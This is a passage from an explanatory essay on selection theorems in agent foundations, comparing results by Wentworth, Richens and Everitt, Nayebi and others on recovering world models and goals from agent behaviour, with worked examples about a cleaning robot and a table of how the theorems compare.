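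This at least narrows the search to one component. But the critic helps with training, and the finished agent can act without it, so correcting a mistake in the critic might not change the agent's behaviour. The critic also outputs a single number, which many different world models could produce. Sensible changes in that number are therefore better evidence that the critic tracks what matters for reward than that it can predict the next state.

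Even recovering a model from behaviour takes more data than the theorems imply. Richens and Everitt's procedure assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy, and Levine lists a finite-sample version as an open problem. If a robot chooses randomly and picks the better of two actions only 55% of the time, an observer has to present the same choice about 270 times to identify the better action with 95% confidence.

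### Combining theorems

Wentworth expected most theorems to settle only one aspect of an agent's type signature, and hoped that many of them together would narrow down the possibilities. Theorems about world models and theorems about goals are the obvious ones to combine. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers the third case, deriving a model from a policy and a set of goals. Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the model and the goal without further assumptions.

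An observer could try to get around this by first giving the robot a series of goals and recovering its model. The observer could then watch what the robot does when nobody has given it a goal, and use the model to infer what it wants. Any error in the model would affect that inference. Suppose the robot will give up at most 0.01 points to avoid the risk of one mopping. If the accident probability is 0.001, the robot must consider an accident as bad as losing 10 points. But the worst-case bound allows an estimate anywhere from 0 to 0.007. At 0.007, the implied loss is about 1.4 points, and as the estimate approaches 0, the implied loss grows without limit. So a small absolute error in the model can make the inferred goal meaningless. Richens and colleagues note that even with a perfect model, fully determining a reward function requires knowing the agent's optimal policy in several environments.

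Richens and Everitt prove results that are easier to combine. An agent with a small regret δ yields a causal model whose error is at most proportional to δ, and planning with a model that has a small error ε gives a regret at most proportional to ε. If the two constants were 5 and 4, an agent with 1% regret would yield a model with at most 5% error, and planning with that model would give at most 20% regret. Errors also build up over long plans. If mopping works with probability 0.8 and the model's estimate is 0.83, the true chance of ten successes in a row is about 0.11, but the predicted chance is about 0.16.

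Some theorems would hold only for most systems, and their exceptions accumulate when an argument combines several theorems. In Wentworth's proposed route to agent structure, natural abstractions would make environments modular, modular environments would produce modular systems, and modularity would help to show that agents have separate parts for goals, models and search. If each of the three steps held for 90% of the relevant cases, the whole argument would hold for about 73% if the exceptions were independent, and for only 70% if they never overlapped.

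The types also have to match. A coherence theorem gives a utility function over the outcomes of bets, and the recovery theorem gives a model over states of the environment:

u : O → ℝ,  P̂ : S × A → ΔS.

Calculating the expected utility of an action requires a third function, f : S → O, which assigns a bet outcome to each state. Neither theorem determines which f is right. Suppose the robot's bets were about whether "the kitchen is clean" at noon, and the owner settled each bet by looking. One possible f counts a state as clean if there is no dirt in the kitchen, and another does so if the owner would see no dirt. The two agree on every bet so far, but they lead to different predictions about whether the robot will sweep dirt under the rug.

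Wentworth expects a future theorem to show that evolved agents' goals take natural abstractions as inputs. Such a theorem could supply f if the same abstractions were the variables of the agent's world model. He also expects an agent's subagents to differ in their world models as well as their utility functions. If they do, recovering a single world model would not be enough.

### How the main theorems compare

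The table covers four of the six requirements, and the theorems barely differ on the other two. None of the theorems in the table shows that gradient descent would find the systems it describes, although Kelly's gambler is part of a selection process, since reinvestment shifts wealth towards better strategies. The theorems also don't guarantee that a structure will survive training on different tasks.

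| Theorem | Allows near-optimal performance? | What the system must do well at, or satisfy | Where the structure is | What it offers other theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | No, in their standard forms | All the bets or choices in the theorem | In behaviour | Utilities over bet outcomes |
| Gooder Regulator | No | Varied tasks after a memory bottleneck | In memory, as labels | Which observations memory separates |
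| Internal model principle | No, but allows small changes to the system | Perfect regulation | In the controller | A copy of the disturbance's dynamics |
| Richens and Everitt | Yes, if regret is small | Every local change, announced in advance | In the policy | A causal model with bounded error |
| Richens and colleagues | Yes, on every goal | A large family of goals | In the policy | Transition probabilities with bounded error |
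| Nayebi | Yes, on average | A chosen distribution of tests | In the policy or in memory | Average errors and required distinctions |
| Harwood and colleagues | No | One reward | In the policy | An amount of information, not a model |
| Natural latents | Yes, in the two defining conditions | Identical predictions about the observations | Not specified | A translation between latents |

The internal model principle comes closest to locating a structure, but it applies only when regulation is perfect. The theorems that allow imperfect performance concern policies or memory and do not determine the architecture. No theorem in the table both allows for realistic errors and identifies a part that an engineer could examine.

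### How far such theorems could take alignment

Wentworth expected sufficiently good selection theorems to go "most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment". He thought their core ideas would eventually combine into a few fundamental theorems of agency, perhaps even one. In a review of his post, DragonGod was also optimistic, arguing that if selection favours a property more and more strongly as optimisation continues, the property should become more reliable as AI systems become more capable. DragonGod compared this to results about sorting, which hold regardless of the hardware. For instance, any method that sorts ten items by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

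The sorting result sets a demanding standard because it gives a specific number for every list length. A theorem about what happens as regret approaches zero doesn't show what a system with 5% regret is like. The theorem of Richens and colleagues fits DragonGod's argument better because its guarantee has explicit numbers and improves as agents succeed at longer goals.

Rohin Shah had more modest expectations. He thought it plausible that the programme would lead to a better understanding of agency and so reveal something about how AI systems behave or how to infer human values. He considered it more useful than other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed. But he was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI, where researchers can use facts about the architecture and training data that a general theorem has to leave out.

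The existing theorems fit Shah's view better. Levine notes that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, and says that a theory that could predict the goal from the training process would be an important advance. Alignment depends heavily on such predictions, and none of the theorems in the table provides them. However, Wentworth's claim was about better theorems than these, so their weakness is only limited evidence against it.

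Selection theorems can already help with the smaller task of designing tests. Suppose a developer expects a regret of 5% and wants to ensure that a robot remembers some fact at least part of the time. By Nayebi's bound, the developer should make the right bet depend clearly on that fact in more than 15% of cases. Wentworth also encouraged researchers to check theorems against real systems, and thought these checks were most useful when they failed. If a robot passed the developer's tests but researchers found no trace of the fact in its memory, either the theorem's assumptions did not fit the robot or the researchers looked in the wrong place.
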